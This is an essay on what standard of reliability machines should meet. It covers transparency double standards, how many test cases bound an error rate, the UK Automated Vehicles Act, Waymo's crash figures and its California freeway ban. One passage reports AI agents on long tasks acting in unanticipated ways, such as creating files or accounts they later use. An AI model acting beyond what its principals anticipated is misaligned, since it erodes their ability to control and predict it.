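Demanding perfection of a machine would be reasonable if a single error would be worse than all the harm the machine could prevent. This is arguably true of a machine that could launch nuclear weapons. But no test could show that such a machine was perfect, so in practice it should be kept away from the launch controls. The same concern applies to humans, and is a reason not to leave the decision to a single officer, who may be tired.

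### Double standards

Philosophers have discussed double standards for people and machines mostly in connection with transparency, which is how well others can find out why an agent made a decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that human decisions also have many transparency problems, and suspect that critics overestimate how well people can explain themselves. For example, the reasons a judge gives for a sentence may not be the ones that influenced her. Zerilli and colleagues think that an algorithm should offer the kind of reasons people give each other, and that regulators needn't ask for more.

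Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

The argument resembles the parity test but goes further. The parity test can show that people don't need a certain degree of transparency to deserve trust, but it can't rule out a good reason to ask for more transparency from a machine.

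Hill objects that people who worry about opaque AI are concerned that it is opaque in a very different way from humans. They aren't assuming that humans are transparent. A nurse may be unable to say why a patient looks ill to her, but her colleagues know what tends to mislead nurses, such as exhaustion at the end of a night shift. Nobody has that much experience with a new program, and it may make mistakes that no nurse would.

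Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard of transparency. They give two arguments against holding algorithms and people to the same standard, and identify two kinds of situation that call for a higher standard for algorithms. The need to repair a machine is a plausible reason to ask for more transparency. After a crash, a court may be satisfied to learn that a car mistook a white lorry for the sky, but the engineers need to know which part of the system caused the mistake so they can fix it in every copy. Nobody asks a human driver for the same information because she can't be repaired in this way.

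Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unfair to reject a program merely because it can't explain itself in ways that people can't either. But if a developer can cheaply keep records that help engineers find faults, a hospital has good reason to ask for them. Such records make the program more useful even if it is already as transparent as the staff.

Transparency also doesn't guarantee reliability, since a program can show every step of its reasoning and still be wrong half the time. An opaque program may be nearly always right. Transparency improves reliability mainly by revealing errors that tests missed. For example, an engineer who could see that a program ignored any sentence containing "the patient says that" might discover its problem with interpreters before it harmed anybody.

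### What tests can establish

Once a hospital has chosen an error rate, it needs to know how many test cases are enough. Suppose a program handles n cases without a failure. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest value that remains is called the 95% upper bound, and it is the solution of

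(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The solution is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without a failure, the upper bound is about 3%.

About 60 cases without a failure are therefore enough to show that a program's error rate is below the 5% error rate of the people in the earlier example. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, and below 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. No number of tests can prove that a program is perfect, because the bound never reaches zero.

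The bound is the error rate at which a program would have only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the tested program is good enough.

Many good programs would also fail. If the limit is one error in 10,000 cases, a program that makes one error in 30,000 is three times better than required, but it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. The testers could decide in advance to allow one error, but they would then need about 47,000 cases. They shouldn't keep testing until the result looks good, because a bad program will sometimes have a lucky run.

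These numbers hold only if the test cases are independent, and independent cases are harder to collect than it may seem. A developer might produce 30,000 test cases by rewording 300 stories in 100 ways each. If the wording makes no difference to whether the program is right, there are only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then 1%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 30,000 independent trials.

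Test cases, like the examples a program learns from, have to come from the same source as the cases it will handle in use. A random sample of 30,000 patients from the health service would include about 600 with interpreters, and the testers would see the program fail on all of them. If the testers instead took all 30,000 from a hospital where nobody needed an interpreter, they would see no failures and conclude that the program is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, when in use it would be wrong once in 50.

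A test is weak evidence about how a program will handle unfamiliar situations. If 1% of the cases in use are unlike anything in the test, the program might get all of them wrong, so the testers can't rule out an error rate of 1%, however many familiar cases it handles correctly. Testing each known kind of case separately helps, but showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of 20 kinds takes about 600,000 trials, and there may be other kinds that nobody has thought of.

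AI agents often face situations that nobody has thought of. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the UK Parliament about several incidents in which agents worked on a task for hours or days with little human involvement and acted in ways that the people who set the task had not anticipated. An agent that works for so long can change its circumstances, for instance by creating files or accounts that it later uses, so testers can't easily list the situations it will face.

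Tests of people have the same weakness. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, far too short to establish that a driver has a low crash rate. It is useful mainly because examiners know from long experience how people who pass go on to drive. Experience with a new program has to come from introducing it gradually, watching the results, and retesting it whenever its developers change it. The program should also refer unfamiliar cases to a person, though it may not recognize all of them.

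### The law on self-driving vehicles

Lawmakers have already had to choose a standard of reliability for self-driving vehicles. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

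This part of the Act is not yet in operation. The government published draft principles in June 2026 and invited comments until September. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would be asked to approve the final statement in 2027. In *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), he had said that the government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Separate rules on permits for self-driving passenger services came into force on May 15, 2026. In a published comment, an expert at the University of Warwick welcomed that these permits expire, which means regulators have to reassess each operator.

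Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, asked the public whether a self-driving vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

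The government points out that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to a later call for evidence still found this standard too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that trying to impose one would delay vehicles that could save lives. This is a reasonable argument against waiting for perfection, but a weaker one against any higher standard, since "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either.

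The government also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one, mainly because there are too few self-driving vehicles in Great Britain to provide enough data. If careful drivers caused one death every 100 million miles, then by the 3/n rule it would take about 300 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving vehicle was no worse.

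The draft principles describe behaviour that regulators can test before they authorize a vehicle, such as detecting hazards early and adapting to the weather. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be about as safe as careful drivers. That may be wrong if the vehicles have faults that careful drivers don't, so what happens after authorization matters too. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that a transport minister confirmed in November that regulators would keep monitoring vehicles in use. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A vehicle that passed every test may become dangerous if a mechanic fits a sensor badly.

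### A low crash rate and a freeway ban

The American robotaxi company Waymo has much more data than anyone has in Britain. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths.

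On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered the same construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, and the cars had kept entering construction zones after the company tried to fix the problem. After the ban, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

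The low rate of injury crashes doesn't show that the ban was a mistake. It covers all roads, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave in the rare places where the road is closed and people may be working on it. Three cars also made the same mistake in the same place, which suggests a shared fault, like the one in the program that misjudges every patient with an interpreter.

California has barred Waymo's cars from freeways until the company can show that they respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In effect, the state will let the machine handle one kind of case only once it meets a standard short of perfection.

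There are also reasons to be careful with the 82% figure. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so many of the miles come from cars that behaved differently from today's. Remote staff also help cars that have trouble, so the figure partly measures human performance. Reimer thinks passengers shouldn't expect perfection, but that the cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if companies want to expand.

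The comparison is with human drivers in general, so it doesn't directly show how Waymo's cars compare with careful drivers. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the drivers in the comparison, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than careful drivers, but nobody has established that careful drivers have half as many.

The figures also may not hold elsewhere. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that results from American cities will carry over to London's complex roads. The UK's draft principles say that comparisons with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances.

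### What crash figures leave out

Avoiding injuries is an important part of driving well, but crash figures depend mostly on how well a car sees, predicts and brakes, so they don't measure moral judgment. A car stops for a child because its designers made it stop for obstacles and people, which makes it what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent. Its crash record doesn't show what it would do if it had to weigh a promise against someone's safety.

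A low crash rate can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose that in some city, 90 car passengers and ten cyclists are injured each year. A new kind of car protects its passengers by passing too close to bicycles, which cuts passenger injuries to ten but doubles cyclist injuries to 20. Total injuries fall by 70%, but the cyclists have good reason to object. Under the UK's draft principles, which aim to prevent this, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

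Other failures don't cause crashes. The London Assembly Transport Committee found that the vehicles on trial in London weren't accessible to wheelchair users. It also heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. A decent taxi driver would help a disabled passenger into the car and take a passenger with chest pains to hospital. A robotaxi could fail to do either and still have the same crash rate.

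A regulator of medical programs could still learn from the driving laws. She could compare a program with competent and careful staff, check each group of patients separately, restrict the program to tasks it has passed, and keep monitoring it. It would be harder to decide what counts as a failure. Some cases are clear, such as ignoring a competent patient's refusal of treatment or giving someone lower priority because of her accent. But when careful and competent doctors disagree about what is right, the regulator has no agreed list of errors to count. The regulator could at least require the program to recognize the disagreement and leave the decision to the patient or her doctor.
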